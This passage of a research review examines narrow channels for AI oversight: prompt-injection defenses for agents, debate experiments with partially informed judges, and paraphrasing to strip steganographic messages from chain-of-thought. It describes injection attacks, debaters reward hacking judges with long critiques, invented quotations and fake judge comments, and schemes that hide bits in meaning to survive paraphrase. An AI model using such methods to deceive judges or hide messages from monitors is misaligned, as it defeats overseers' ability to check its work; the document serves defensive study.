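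Controlling the steps doesn't stop an attacker from steering the agent towards a harmful step already in the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that look at a screen and click on things. The planner has to anticipate whatever might appear on the screen, so its programs contained about 40 branches on average, compared with about 4 for AgentDojo tasks. One branch might close a cookie notice, so an attacker can make an advertisement look like one, and the agent will click on it and go to the attacker's website. The agent is following its approved plan, and it has no practical way to list every button that is safe to click. With large closed-source models, these agents kept at most 57% of the performance of unrestricted ones, though the design improved the performance of smaller open-source models by up to 19%.

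The protection also doesn't cover the person who eventually reads the text. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes a system that blocked all but one of AgentDojo's attacks while completing about as many tasks as CaMeL. In the exception, a user asked the agent to book a hotel, and an attacker had planted a recommendation for a different one in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews to the user, including the attacker's recommendation, which counted as a successful attack.

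### A reader that can return only a date

Suppose an AI assistant manages the calendar for a company whose code change goes live on 20 June, after a security review on 12 June. The component that reads the emails about the review can return only a date within the next year, which is one of 365 answers, or about 8.5 bits.

A hostile email that appears to come from the security team says the review has moved to 30 June and asks the assistant to forward the engineer's whole calendar. The reader can only return a date from the list, so it returns "30 June" and the request for the calendar goes no further. But the actor moves the meeting to that date, and the change goes live ten days before the review. The attacker has used an ordinary answer from the list to get unreviewed code into the program.

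The reader might have detected that the sender's address was misspelt, but it could only return a date. If an email contained no date, the reader would have to return a made-up one.

The designers can fix both problems by adding "no date" to the list and including a yes-or-no field for "looks fraudulent". The form then has 732 possible answers, or about 9.5 bits. The one extra bit lets the reader flag suspected fraud, and the form still can't carry an order from the hostile email.

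An email that takes control of the reader can prevent the alarm by making the reader answer "no" to the fraud question. If the reader sees several emails together, a hostile one can also make it report a genuine one as fraudulent. Giving each email to a separate copy of the reader, as in the invoice example, prevents this second attack. To guard against the first, the company needs evidence outside the email author's control. Mail software can often check whether a message came from the address it claims, and the actor can safely receive the result as another yes-or-no value.

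The actor also needs a rule for what to do when the answer is "yes". It could leave the meeting where it is and ask the engineer to phone the security team. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that can ask its user to vouch for untrusted data before the agent uses it. This lets the user stop a bad decision, though frequent requests would defeat much of the purpose of having an assistant.

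### Tasks that fit a form

Many tasks don't require the actor to see any untrusted content. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* sorts the 97 AgentDojo tasks by what the actor needs to know. The counts here are calculated from its percentages. In 26 tasks, the actor only has to move data from one place to another, such as forwarding three emails. In another 51, a reader has to process the text, for example by summarising it, but the actor can pass on the result without seeing it. The other 20 require the actor to choose its steps based on the content, and 16 of those involve banking or messaging.

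Some of those 20 tasks may need very little information. If a user asks an agent to read some emails and set up a meeting if anyone has requested one, the actor needs one bit to decide whether to open the calendar. The reader can then put the time and names into a sealed variable, which the calendar software opens. The benchmark tests of FIDES left out limited answers like this, so they don't show how many of the 20 tasks FIDES could complete with them.

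Fixed formats suit work where the designers can list the possible next steps in advance and the choice depends on a time, a quantity, a category or a yes or no. Examples include scheduling, sorting files and rating products. Free text is much harder to avoid when an agent has to diagnose an unusual bug or carry out requests emailed by a colleague, because the details that matter are often ones that nobody thought to include in the format.

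Warnings about unfamiliar dangers have the same problem. A reader can use a form to report that something is wrong, and even on which line, but not to explain a problem the form's designers never imagined. One compromise is to have the alarm stop the action and send the original material to a person. That person then sees the attacker's words in full, but only when a reader has already raised the alarm.

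## Experiments with judges who see only part of the evidence

The proofs about debate assume an ideal judge. In experiments, researchers can use a person or a trained model as the judge, hide most of the evidence, and count how often the honest side still wins.

### Judging a picture from a few pixels

Irving and colleagues tested their proposal for debate on small images of handwritten digits. Two AI debaters saw the whole image, while the judge, an image classifier, saw only the pixels they revealed. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. They took turns revealing pixels until the judge had four, or six in another version. Neither could fake a pixel, but the debater arguing for the wrong digit could choose the most misleading ones. Four pixels carry at most about 70 bits, counting position and brightness, which is between the 27 bits Christiano felt comfortable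 with and the 100 that worried him.

Irving and colleagues trained the judge to recognise digits from random pixels, which gave them a baseline. They then ran the debate under two rules. In the first, the liar had to commit to a wrong digit at the start, and the judge compared only the two digits in dispute. In the second, the liar didn't have to commit to a digit and won if the judge picked any wrong one.

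| Pixels shown | Judge is right, random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar uncommitted | Honest debater wins, liar committed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The abstract reports the results in the last column, but comparing them with the results for random pixels isn't quite fair, because a judge choosing between two digits has fewer ways to go wrong than one choosing among ten. When the liar is uncommitted, the judge chooses among all ten digits, as it does with random pixels, and debate adds 11.5 percentage points with four pixels and 15 with six. Commitment also hurts the liar directly, by preventing it from switching to whichever digit best fits the pixels already revealed.

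Moving second was an advantage. With four pixels and an uncommitted liar, the honest debater won 68.4% of the time when it moved second and 51.0% when it moved first. With a committed liar, the gap was about 3 points.

The liar was a strong opponent, because both debaters searched thousands of possible continuations before each move and used the judge to evaluate them. But nobody tried to mislead the judge in the random-pixel condition, so the experiment doesn't show how well a liar could mislead the judge without an opponent.

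Most of the successful lies were claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. For example, a liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably because their rules let debaters reveal only pixels that were part of the digit. The best way to show that a 5 isn't an 8 is to point at the empty space where the 8 would have a stroke, which the rules didn't allow.

They also built a website where people could play a similar game with a photo of a cat or a dog. The debaters can say anything and draw rectangles on a blank canvas, but each can reveal only one pixel to the judge. Suppose Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue that the photo shows a dog, says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would also be green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Bob has to keep inventing explanations until the two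 disagree about a single pixel, which Alice then reveals.

Alice rarely needs to reveal anything earlier. If she lied about a pixel's colour, Bob could reveal that pixel and win, so his silence suggests that she is telling the truth. Christiano played three rounds of a similar game in which the judge could look at one disputed pixel, and thought the honest player could win quite easily. Irving and colleagues found it extremely difficult to lie once the players knew what they were doing. Neither Christiano nor Irving and colleagues reported win rates or a control condition. The game also restricts only the judge's evidence, so a persuasive liar can still say anything in the conversation.

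### One step of an argument at a time

An experiment by Ought (2020) came closer to Christiano's group, because no judge saw a whole argument. An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with smaller claims, each backed by quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations to undermine each step.

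Participants saw one step without the rest of the argument and estimated how likely that step was to hold. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted the original claim only if every step passed. The analysis covered 49 claims and 2,722 judgments.

For comparison, some participants saw only the claim and did no better than chance. With the full arguments, Ought accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones, for an accuracy of 69%. But it had already seen the data when it chose the rule for combining people's estimates, and it chose that rule to keep the number of accepted false claims low. Three other settings it published gave accuracies between 55% and 67%. Under the setting it used to study mistakes, it accepted 9 false claims and rejected 12 true ones.

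In 8 of those 9 cases, judges hadn't noticed that an important piece of evidence was missing. One false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political message had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The reviewer was glad that its artistic view of history had spread. The supporting claims sounded close enough, and the opposing expert could answer only with quotations, but the reviewer never wrote what they were not glad about.

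A dozen-word rebuttal, shorter than the 200-character quotations the experts worked with, would have exposed the problem. The channel had enough bits for this rebuttal, but its format didn't allow it. The format in the digit debates similarly kept debaters from showing an empty space.

In other cases, the evidence was too long for a short quotation. For example, one review called some activists "kids" and "brats", which made them sound like high school students. The clues that they were immature adults were scattered through the review. Ought proposed letting experts write rebuttals in their own words and using larger arguments with simpler steps, but hadn't tested either change.

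### Debates over a story the judge can't read

In later experiments, one judge followed the whole debate but could not read the text it was about. For *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) recruited 19 people, including 12 students from a university debate team. The judge chose between two answers to a question about a science-fiction story. Two debaters who had read the story each argued for a different answer, in turns of up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 could be quotations. Software marked the quotations as genuine.

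In the control condition, called consultancy, the judge questioned a single adviser instead. The adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time and had twice as much space per turn. Judges were right after 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies. An adviser arguing for the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. Judges did better in debates even though they saw less of the story, an average of 3.5% compared with 5.8% in consultancies.

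When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and advisers, debate made no clear difference. Judges were 78% accurate with debate and 80% accurate with advisers. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers and often reused quotations.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, got better results from AI debaters, mainly GPT-4-Turbo. Debaters had three turns of up to 150 words each. For each turn, the debater wrote up to 16 versions of its argument, and another model picked the most persuasive. The researchers trained 30 human judges, kept 21 for the main test, and also used AI judges.

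| Who judged and who argued | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | Not tested | 74% | 84% |
| People judging AI models (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| An AI model judging AI models (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Making the debaters more persuasive raised the AI judge's accuracy, while making a lone adviser more persuasive lowered it. The judge's gullibility may explain part of this difference. In the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael said that this judge believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time. In a follow-up led by Samuel Arnesen, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge was trained to express more realistic confidence, and stronger debaters still improved its accuracy.

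These judges saw only part of the evidence, but they weren't low-bandwidth overseers in Christiano's sense because they read too much text. At Shannon's rate of one bit per letter, a 900-word debate holds about 4,500 bits, which is 45 times the amount that worried Christiano.

Khan and colleagues also gave an AI judge only the quotations from a debate, only the arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with the quotations alone and least accurate with the arguments alone. Debaters defending a wrong answer could misrepresent the story in their own prose, but the certified quotations had to come from its actual text. Khan and colleagues kept the arguments in their main experiment because they considered them more natural for human readers.

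This is good evidence for narrowing the channel, at least for an AI judge of that period. But the quotation-only rule that protected this judge resembles the one that stopped Ought's experts from exposing false claims. The results may differ because quotations work well for exposing a lie that the text contradicts, but badly when the problem is something the text never mentions.

The errors that Michael and colleagues found also suggest that judges often went wrong because they weren't shown important evidence. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the honest debater failed to present important evidence when it was needed. In 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. Only 8% involved a judge swayed by rhetoric or style. A debate could fall into more than one of these categories. In 52% of the failed consultancies, the judge failed to get the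 decisive evidence from a dishonest adviser.

### A fixed transcript or a conversation

A conversation gives a manipulator more chances to adapt to the overseer, which is a reason to show the overseer one fixed message instead. But a conversation also lets the overseer ask about what the message leaves out. Michael and colleagues described consultancies in which careful questioning got the truth from a dishonest adviser.

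Khan and colleagues compared people who read a finished debate with people who could question the debaters after each round, and found both groups equally accurate. AI judges did slightly worse when a model questioned the debaters. But when AI judges heard from only one adviser, they became more accurate over more rounds, because advisers defending the wrong answer became less persuasive.

In debate, the judge seems to lose little by staying silent, probably because the opponent asks the difficult questions anyway. An overseer who hears from only one system has no opponent to ask them, so a fixed message may hurt the overseer more than the system. One brief message doesn't guarantee safety either, since very short strings have misled some AI judges.

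These experiments don't settle how well conversation works for manipulating people. The judges had never read the story and began with no strong opinion about it. A fixed message might change fewer minds than a conversation but still leave people with worse judgments, if it omits a fact they would have uncovered by asking one question.

### When nothing is hidden

The debaters in the story experiments could help just by showing the judge passages from a text it couldn't see. To learn whether debate also helps people check reasoning, researchers have tried tasks where the judge sees as much as the debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) included both kinds of task. When nothing was hidden from the judge, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

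In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) clarified when debate helps. Their AI judges saw a programming problem or a logic puzzle together with a stronger model's complete answer. In the control, the stronger model defended its answer unopposed. In the debates, a critic could agree or disagree with the answer.

Debate helped in three of five pairings of a judge with a stronger model. In those three, judges accepted wrong answers 7.3 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. A single critique worked as well as a full exchange of replies.

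In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting wrong answers. Once the judges had a critique to read, they also checked much less themselves and treated the critic's opinion as testimony. A flag can therefore do harm if the overseer reads it instead of looking at the evidence.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested 507 people across five set-ups. The questions covered scientific and technical topics such as supersonic aircraft, and about half the participants started with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued opposite sides in three turns of up to 100 words each, with no hidden text to quote. Debate raised people's accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a lone adviser, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

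The final accuracy of 57.6% is far below the 88% that Khan and colleagues reported, but the tasks and the participants' starting beliefs differed too much to attribute the gap to the missing quotations. Combining several people's verdicts, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards brought no improvement.

Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4% but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%.

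In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), people judged claims about COVID-19 more accurately after a debate than after a consultancy with a single adviser. Among people with mainstream views who stayed wrong, consultancy increased confidence about twice as much as debate did.

### Limiting the critic's words

Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* is the most direct test of a narrower channel. It trained the debaters against the judge instead of only prompting them. One debater, Alice, solved a maths problem, and another, Bob, criticised her solution. A weaker AI judge read the problem, the whole solution and the critique, then decided whether Alice's answer was right. Alice received a higher reward when the judge accepted her answer, and Bob did when the judge rejected it.

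In early runs with no length limit, Bob learned to exploit the judge's preference for long arguments. Bob's critiques grew much longer and soon won on almost every problem, whether or not Alice was right. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words stopped this. With a limit, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% when trained without a critic.

Without a critic, Alice had learned the cruder trick of inserting comments into her solutions written as if by the judge or Bob. About 90% of her solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training. Her late solutions in the debate runs didn't contain them.

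The researchers thought the word limits kept Bob from explaining subtle errors in enough depth, but they didn't measure the effect. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, so any loss from cutting the limit from 150 words to 50 was too small to notice. Longer explanations might still help, but the runs that allowed them failed.

Short critiques didn't protect a weaker judge. When the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before it answered, Bob won by bluffing. He invented quotations from Alice's solution and falsely said that she had misread the problem, and the judge often believed him. Widening the channel to let Alice reply briefly to Bob's accusations made the judge more accurate.

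In another run, the researchers tested how hard it is to flag a real error. They trained Bob with the correct answers available, and Bob learned to tell good solutions from bad ones reasonably well. When they instead rewarded Bob for convincing the judge of the truth, Bob improved only slowly. They suspected that the judge was too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from. A critic that can identify an error and has room to describe it can still fail to convince the overseer.

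The researchers also tried making Alice write her solution as numbered steps, each with a length limit, so that the judge could check one small piece at a time, as the debate proofs recommend. Accuracy peaked lower than in ordinary training without a critic and then fell faster. They guessed that following the format took effort away from the maths.

### Which experiments test both sides

A judge's accuracy reflects both exploitation and flagging. The judge can reach a wrong verdict because a lie was persuasive or because the truthful side explained itself badly, and accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two. An experiment can measure both exploitation and flagging only if one participant tries to mislead the judge and another has a chance to expose the attempt.

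| Experiment | Does anyone try to mislead? | Can anyone flag the error? | Changes to the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit images | Yes | Yes | Four or six pixels |
| Film reviews | Yes | Only by quoting | Claim alone, quotations, or smaller claims as well |
| Hidden stories, debate | Yes | Yes | Quotations, arguments or both |
| Hidden stories, one adviser | Yes, half the time | No | Quotations, arguments or both |
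| Code and logic puzzles | Not on purpose | Yes | One critique or several replies |
| Scientific claims, debate | Yes | Yes | None |
| Maths training | Yes, if it earns reward | Yes | 50, 100, 150 or unlimited words |

The consultancies measure only exploitation, since nobody contradicts a dishonest adviser. The code and logic experiment mostly measures flagging, because its critics were free to agree with a correct answer. Ought reported accepted false claims and rejected true ones separately, as testing the conjecture requires, but had no group that read the whole argument. The maths experiment had a wide channel to compare with the narrow ones, but its researchers gave no accuracy figures for the unlimited runs.

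The truthful side also has an easy job in most of these designs, because it already knows the right answer and has a strong incentive to speak up. A real system might be unsure whether it has found a flaw, or might gain nothing from reporting one.

The exploits are mild too. Most of the liars wanted the judge to pick a wrong answer, and nobody tried to threaten the judge or turn them against the people running the experiment. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that even a correct verdict can conceal manipulation. A debater can win with the right answer and true evidence, but choose that evidence to influence what the judge believes about something else. For example, a code reviewer might rightly approve a safe change but come away convinced that the next one needs no tests, and this would count as a success if only accuracy were scored.

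## Experiments with paraphrasing

Word limits and quotation rules narrow a channel by reducing what the overseer reads, while a paraphraser narrows it by rewording the text, without necessarily shortening it.

### How a rewrite loses information

The code-change note can hide 50 bits in its fifty choices between synonyms. If its author could also give it any of 1,000 different meanings, that choice would add about 10 bits. An ideal paraphraser would produce text that depends only on the meaning, so all 2^50 wordings of the same note would lead to the same result. The rewritten note would carry only about 10 bits, and no reader could recover the other 50 from it.

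A paraphraser can hide the author's original word choices by using one standard wording for each meaning or by choosing a wording at random. Changing the words in a predictable way isn't enough. If the paraphraser always swapped "quick" and "fast", the note would look different, but a reader could still work out which word the author chose. Real language models standardise some phrases, replace others predictably and copy the rest.

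A system can use hidden information to exploit its overseers in two ways. It can send a hidden message to another model, for example to ask a second AI reviewer to approve a change. It can also hide reasoning steps in its chain of thought and use them later, so that a reviewer who reads the chain of thought misses them.

A warning that a line of code lets anyone delete an account doesn't depend on exact wording. An ideal paraphraser would therefore keep the warning while scrambling any message hidden in the wording. The conjecture about narrow channels relies on this kind of difference.

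### Choosing a paraphraser

The next reader sees only the paraphraser's output, so a dishonest paraphraser could soften a warning, drop it, or add its own message. A copy of the system under review is a poor choice of paraphraser because it may recognise a hidden message and have the same reasons to pass it on. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) recommended a model too weak to read or keep the hidden information. In most of the paper's experiments, GPT-3.5 rewrote answers from GPT-4.

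They thought a weaker model could often paraphrase well, because rewording an answer is usually easier than producing it. But a weak paraphraser may not understand the text. In a program, it might not know whether it can safely swap two function calls. If it keeps their order, any information encoded in that order survives, and if it swaps them, the program may break.

A paraphraser may also understand the problem but be unable to write a replacement. Roger and Greenblatt gave the example of a large prime number in cryptographic code. The paraphraser might suspect that the choice of number is meaningful, but be unable to generate another suitable prime. Roger and Greenblatt suggested penalising text that is hard to paraphrase, for instance by marking down a program that doesn't take its primes from a standard library. A company could extend this to a style guide that removes optional choices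 from its code. These measures help little if the best trusted paraphraser is much less capable than the systems whose text it rewrites.

### Three bits per kilobyte

Roger and Greenblatt first showed that hidden reasoning could be useful to a model. In their task, GPT-3.5-Turbo had to infer a user's politics from an indirect clue and then agree with the user. When it answered directly, it agreed 54% of the time. After they trained it to conceal an intermediate step in its answer, it agreed 80% of the time. In two of the six training runs, however, it didn't learn to use the hidden step accurately.

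They then measured how much hidden information a paraphraser lets through. An encoder answers a question while hiding a random string of n bits in the answer. The paraphraser rewrites the answer, and a decoder tries to recover the string. If the decoder recovers all of it in a fraction f of cases and learns nothing in the others, the capacity of the channel is

C = n − f log₂(1/f) − (1 − f) log₂[(2^n − 1)/(1 − f)].

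For long strings, the estimated capacity is roughly f times n, where f is the fraction of answers from which the decoder recovers the whole string and n is the string's length in bits. For example, if the decoder recovered a 30-bit string from one answer in ten, the estimate would be about 2.5 bits per answer. The formula doesn't count partly recovered strings, so the estimate can be too low, but two other ways of estimating capacity gave similar results.

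The encoders and decoders were programs that could call language models any number of times. Roger and Greenblatt wanted these programs to hide information better than a model of the time could on its own, so that their estimate would be cautious. They tested the programs on 256 general instructions and 254 maths questions.

Some of the schemes hid several bits per answer without visibly lowering its quality. Paraphrasing almost always reduced the hidden information to below 2 bits per answer, or about 3 bits per kilobyte of text. Only the schemes that harmed the answers most got more than 1 bit through. An extra check for odd-looking answers caught the most blatant scheme, but a version adjusted to avoid that check still got an average of 2 bits through.

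At 3 bits per kilobyte, a system would need well over a thousand words to send the 20 bits that identify one line in a million. But 100 kilobytes of reasoning could carry 300 bits, which is why Roger and Greenblatt proposed paraphrasing at several points in a long chain of thought. Even 3 bits may be too many if the sender chooses them well, as Schroeder de Witt argued about leaks.

An AI judge scored each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. Paraphrasing lowered the scores by 8% on the general instructions and by very little on the maths questions. A paraphraser that also saw the question, and kept only what was relevant to it, preserved nearly all of GPT-4's advantage over GPT-3.5. This was better than having GPT-3.5 write new reasoning to go with GPT-4's final answer. However, the judge rated how good the reasoning looked, not whether the final answer was correct.

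Paraphrasing was also cheap. At October 2023 prices it added 5% to the cost of GPT-4, though it made answers take about 50% longer.

The 3-bit figure applies to hand-built schemes and 2023 models, so it isn't a limit on what current systems can hide. It also excludes attacks on the paraphraser itself. Roger and Greenblatt assumed that developers would train the paraphraser after the other model was finished and could therefore fix such weaknesses.

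### What a stronger rewrite destroys

The 2023 experiments compared whole answers, which makes it hard to tell whether paraphrasing removed a detail that mattered. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) used a task with a definite right answer in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*. They measured both the hidden messages that survived paraphrasing and the damage to ordinary content. Their results are the clearest evidence so far on this trade-off.

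In the task, a model reads a loan application and writes a summary. In a separate run, the same model sees only the summary and decides whether to accept the application. In the artificial data, the applicant's nationality always determines the correct decision, while income and expenses predict it only about 70% of the time. The summary is not allowed to mention nationality, so the model can do better than 70% only by hiding one bit of information in the summary.

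Anwar and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, to use six hiding schemes. Two relied on formatting, two on wording or grammar, and two on meaning. Before paraphrasing, the model made the correct decision every time with all six.

The original, untrained version of the model then paraphrased 1,000 summaries for each scheme, once with mild instructions and once with strong ones. The mild instructions were to use a standard style and keep every detail. The strong ones were to disrupt every feature of the text that might carry a signal while preserving the meaning. Anwar and colleagues then had the same untrained model compare 100 original summaries per scheme with their paraphrases, looking for changed, missing or invented facts.

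| Where the bit was hidden | Correct decisions, mild | Correct decisions, strong | Damaged summaries, mild | Damaged summaries, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting, first scheme | 100% | 61% | 2% | 12% |
| Formatting, second scheme | 96% | 74% | 4% | 12% |
| Word choice | 84% | 38% | 5% | 24% |
| Grammar | 50% | 52% | 0% | 16% |
| Meaning, first scheme | 100% | 95% | 3% | 19% |
| Meaning, second scheme | 100% | 100% | 6% | 14% |

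Guessing would recover the hidden bit half the time, and by that standard the mild paraphraser removed it from only one of the six schemes. The strong paraphraser disrupted all four schemes that relied on form but barely affected the two that relied on meaning. The 38% accuracy for word choice doesn't indicate better protection than 50% would, because the model was wrong so often that the rewrites must have been misleading it in a consistent way. Training on paraphrased summaries might have taught it to adjust, but it had none.

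Some paraphrases introduced serious errors. One presented annual expenses of $18,742 as monthly, overstating them by a factor of twelve. Others replaced exact amounts with vague descriptions or changed 12 years to "a decade and a half".

Anwar and colleagues then tested whether such errors change decisions. They gave 2,000 summaries with nothing hidden in them to a model that knew none of the schemes. After strong paraphrasing, the model's accuracy fell only from 69% to 66%, but it accepted more applications, both good and bad. It accepted 74% of good applications, up from 71%, and 41% of bad ones (its false-negative rate), up from 33%. The paraphraser had blurred the high expenses and negative cash flow that should have led to a rejection. Mild paraphrasing left the false-negative rate almost unchanged, at 34%.

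This effect would matter most to the code reviewer. If a paraphraser changes a note from "three of the four callers check permission" to "callers generally check permission", the note still sounds accurate, but the reviewer no longer has a reason to look for the fourth caller.

Neither set of instructions removed the hidden bits while leaving the content intact. This is consistent with the figure from 2023, since a channel that passes 3 bits per kilobyte can still carry the single bit the loan model needed.

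Better paraphrasing could help against schemes that hide information in formatting or wording, but not against those that hide it in meaning. Someone summarising a loan application can leave out a fact, or describe the same career as a strength or a weakness. If those choices encode the hidden bit, every faithful paraphrase preserves it, because reversing them would change the meaning. To remove the bit, a trusted reader would have to check the summary against the original application and correct it, which is much more work than rewording it.

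A paraphraser changes the form of a message but keeps its meaning, so it lets through misleading arguments as well as honest warnings.

Anwar and colleagues taught their model each scheme directly, and every scheme had a single purpose. Schemes that develop on their own during training might be less regular and easier to disrupt, or might combine several kinds of signal. The experiment shows that paraphrasing can fail, but not how often it would fail against a system that had developed its own scheme.

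### Comparing two readers

Anwar and colleagues also proposed a way to detect a hidden message without removing it. They give the same text to two models, a receiver that may be able to decode the message and a trusted sentinel of similar ability that can't. If the text improves the receiver's decisions more than the sentinel's, it probably contains something that only the receiver can use.

Let I_rec be the receiver's gain in accuracy from seeing the text and I_sen the sentinel's gain. The steganographic gap is

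Δ = I_rec − I_sen,

and dividing it by I_rec gives the share of the useful information that the sentinel misses. In one test, a model used private codewords while keeping track of a series of coin flips. Its text improved its own accuracy by 52 percentage points and improved the accuracy of a sentinel that knew some of the codewords by 37. The gap was 15 points, or 29% of the useful information.

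The method detected all six schemes in the loan summaries, with gaps of 27 to 52 points. After strong paraphrasing, the gap barely changed for the two schemes that hid messages in the text's meaning, which correctly indicated that those messages had survived.

The gap depends on how useful the hidden information is, so a single bit that decides the outcome produces a larger gap than a thousand irrelevant bits, which produce none. This suits the problem better than a bit count, but the tester has to guess which decision the message is meant to influence. The method also misses a message that the receiver saves for later, and a receiver that knows about the test could perform badly on purpose. A sentinel that is worse at the task can cause a false alarm. With one formatting scheme, the sentinel was right only 48% of the time. When Anwar and colleagues asked it to rewrite each summary in its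 own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65% and much of the apparent gap disappeared.

A different kind of paraphraser, trained with the same measure, earned reward for closing the gap without changing the receiver's answers. Deleting the message would have changed those answers, so the paraphraser learned to make the message readable to the sentinel. This nearly eliminated the gap. The result has so far been shown only on the coin-flip task, but an overseer would usually rather read a hidden message than have it erased.

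### Testing Claude's reasoning with paraphrases

Anthropic has used paraphrasing to check whether its own models hide reasoning. *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* introduced the test in 2025 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Researchers collected 10,000 chains of thought that had led an early version of the model to correct answers in maths, and had an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, paraphrase them. They then trained one copy of the base model on the originals and another on the paraphrases. Training one model on another's output is called distillation.

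The two copies scored about the same. If Claude had been relying on signals hidden in its wording, the copy that learned from paraphrases should have done worse. Other copies learned to leave the chain of thought empty or to fill it by counting to 3,000, and both kinds did badly. The model therefore needed the content of the reasoning, not just extra space to compute.

A commenter on *Do reasoning models use their scratchpad like we do?* suggested a more direct test: paraphrasing each chunk while the model was still working, so that it never continued from its own wording. Anthropic had explored this and found that the interruptions made the comparison unreliable. Asking the model to divide its thoughts into blocks, even without paraphrasing them, lowered its accuracy in maths by 7%.

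In the system card released with Claude Opus 4.6 in 2026, Anthropic reported repeating the distillation test with 11,000 chains of thought and a newer paraphraser that copied fewer long passages. The two copies scored very similarly on AIME 2025, a maths competition. Anthropic concluded that people can probably understand most of the information the model uses from its chain of thought on maths tasks. The test used a version of Opus 4.6 from after most of its reinforcement learning but before the end of training.

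Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model released in April, reported the same kind of test. Both copies solved about 86.4% of the maths problems, according to *Section 4b*, an online summary of that card.

Anwar and colleagues think these results are hard to interpret. Equal scores could mean that the chains of thought contained nothing hidden, or that the hidden information survived paraphrasing and both copies learned from it. The base model might also fail to pick up a hidden code from a limited number of examples. Unequal scores would also be ambiguous, because the paraphraser could have removed a hidden signal or damaged the ordinary reasoning. Anthropic had acknowledged several of these problems when it introduced the test.

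The loan experiment doesn't show that Anthropic's conclusion was wrong. Anwar and colleagues took its mild instructions from Anthropic's 2025 prompt, but adapted them to a different subject and gave them to a different model, and Anthropic had changed its prompt by the time it tested Opus 4.6. Maths also offers some ways to hide a signal in meaning, but fewer than a loan summary does.

A more basic limit is that the test measures only how well the copies do maths. If a model hid a message to another AI in its chain of thought, removing the message wouldn't lower the score, because the message wouldn't help solve the problem. Equal scores are therefore fairly good evidence that Claude didn't need hidden signals in formatting or wording to solve these problems, but little evidence that its reasoning contained no hidden messages.

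### Hiding a message and hiding a calculation

How much a paraphraser has to block depends on what models can learn to hide. In *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*, Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) found that models learn to pass on hidden information much more easily than they learn to reason with it.

The researchers asked models to answer an ordinary request while hiding a list of numbers in the answer. In the message condition, the prompt supplied the numbers. In the reasoning condition, the model had to calculate each number using the previous hidden result, for example by keeping a running total. A second AI model rated how suspicious the answers looked.

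Several leading models could hide a message accurately without arousing suspicion when given only instructions and examples. In the reasoning condition, they got the first few steps right and then did no better than guessing. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first steps internally and wrote them down in hidden form, but did not use them to continue.

Reinforcement learning gave a similar result. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B learned to hide messages almost perfectly in about a hundred training steps. After 760 steps in the reasoning condition, it got 69% of the hidden values right, compared with 50% for guessing. When Schulz and colleagues instead trained models on worked examples, the models needed 2.4 to 20 times as many steps to learn hidden reasoning as to learn to hide messages, and some never learned hidden reasoning.

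The exception was a packing problem, in which the model tries many combinations of items before choosing the best. GPT-5.5 got the hidden calculation right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it had to answer without writing anything down. Qwen3.6 learned to hide the calculation perfectly within about twenty steps of reinforcement learning. A larger Qwen model learned to do this even when its reward depended only on the final answer.

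Schulz and colleagues suspect that this task is easier because the model can pick its trial combinations arbitrarily and so can focus on the hidden calculation. They point out that the work of AI agents involves many arbitrary choices, such as the names of variables in a program. A paraphraser could rename the variables, but Roger and Greenblatt expected a weak paraphraser to struggle with code.

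For now, these results are reassuring about hidden reasoning but less so about hidden messages, because signaling another AI to approve a change takes only a few bits and no hidden calculation. The experiments may also understate what the best systems could learn, because Schulz and colleagues tested leading models only by prompting them and gave further training only to models below the frontier.

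### During training or only at use

Developers also have to decide when to paraphrase. In *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, Schulz (2025) considered this as part of a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

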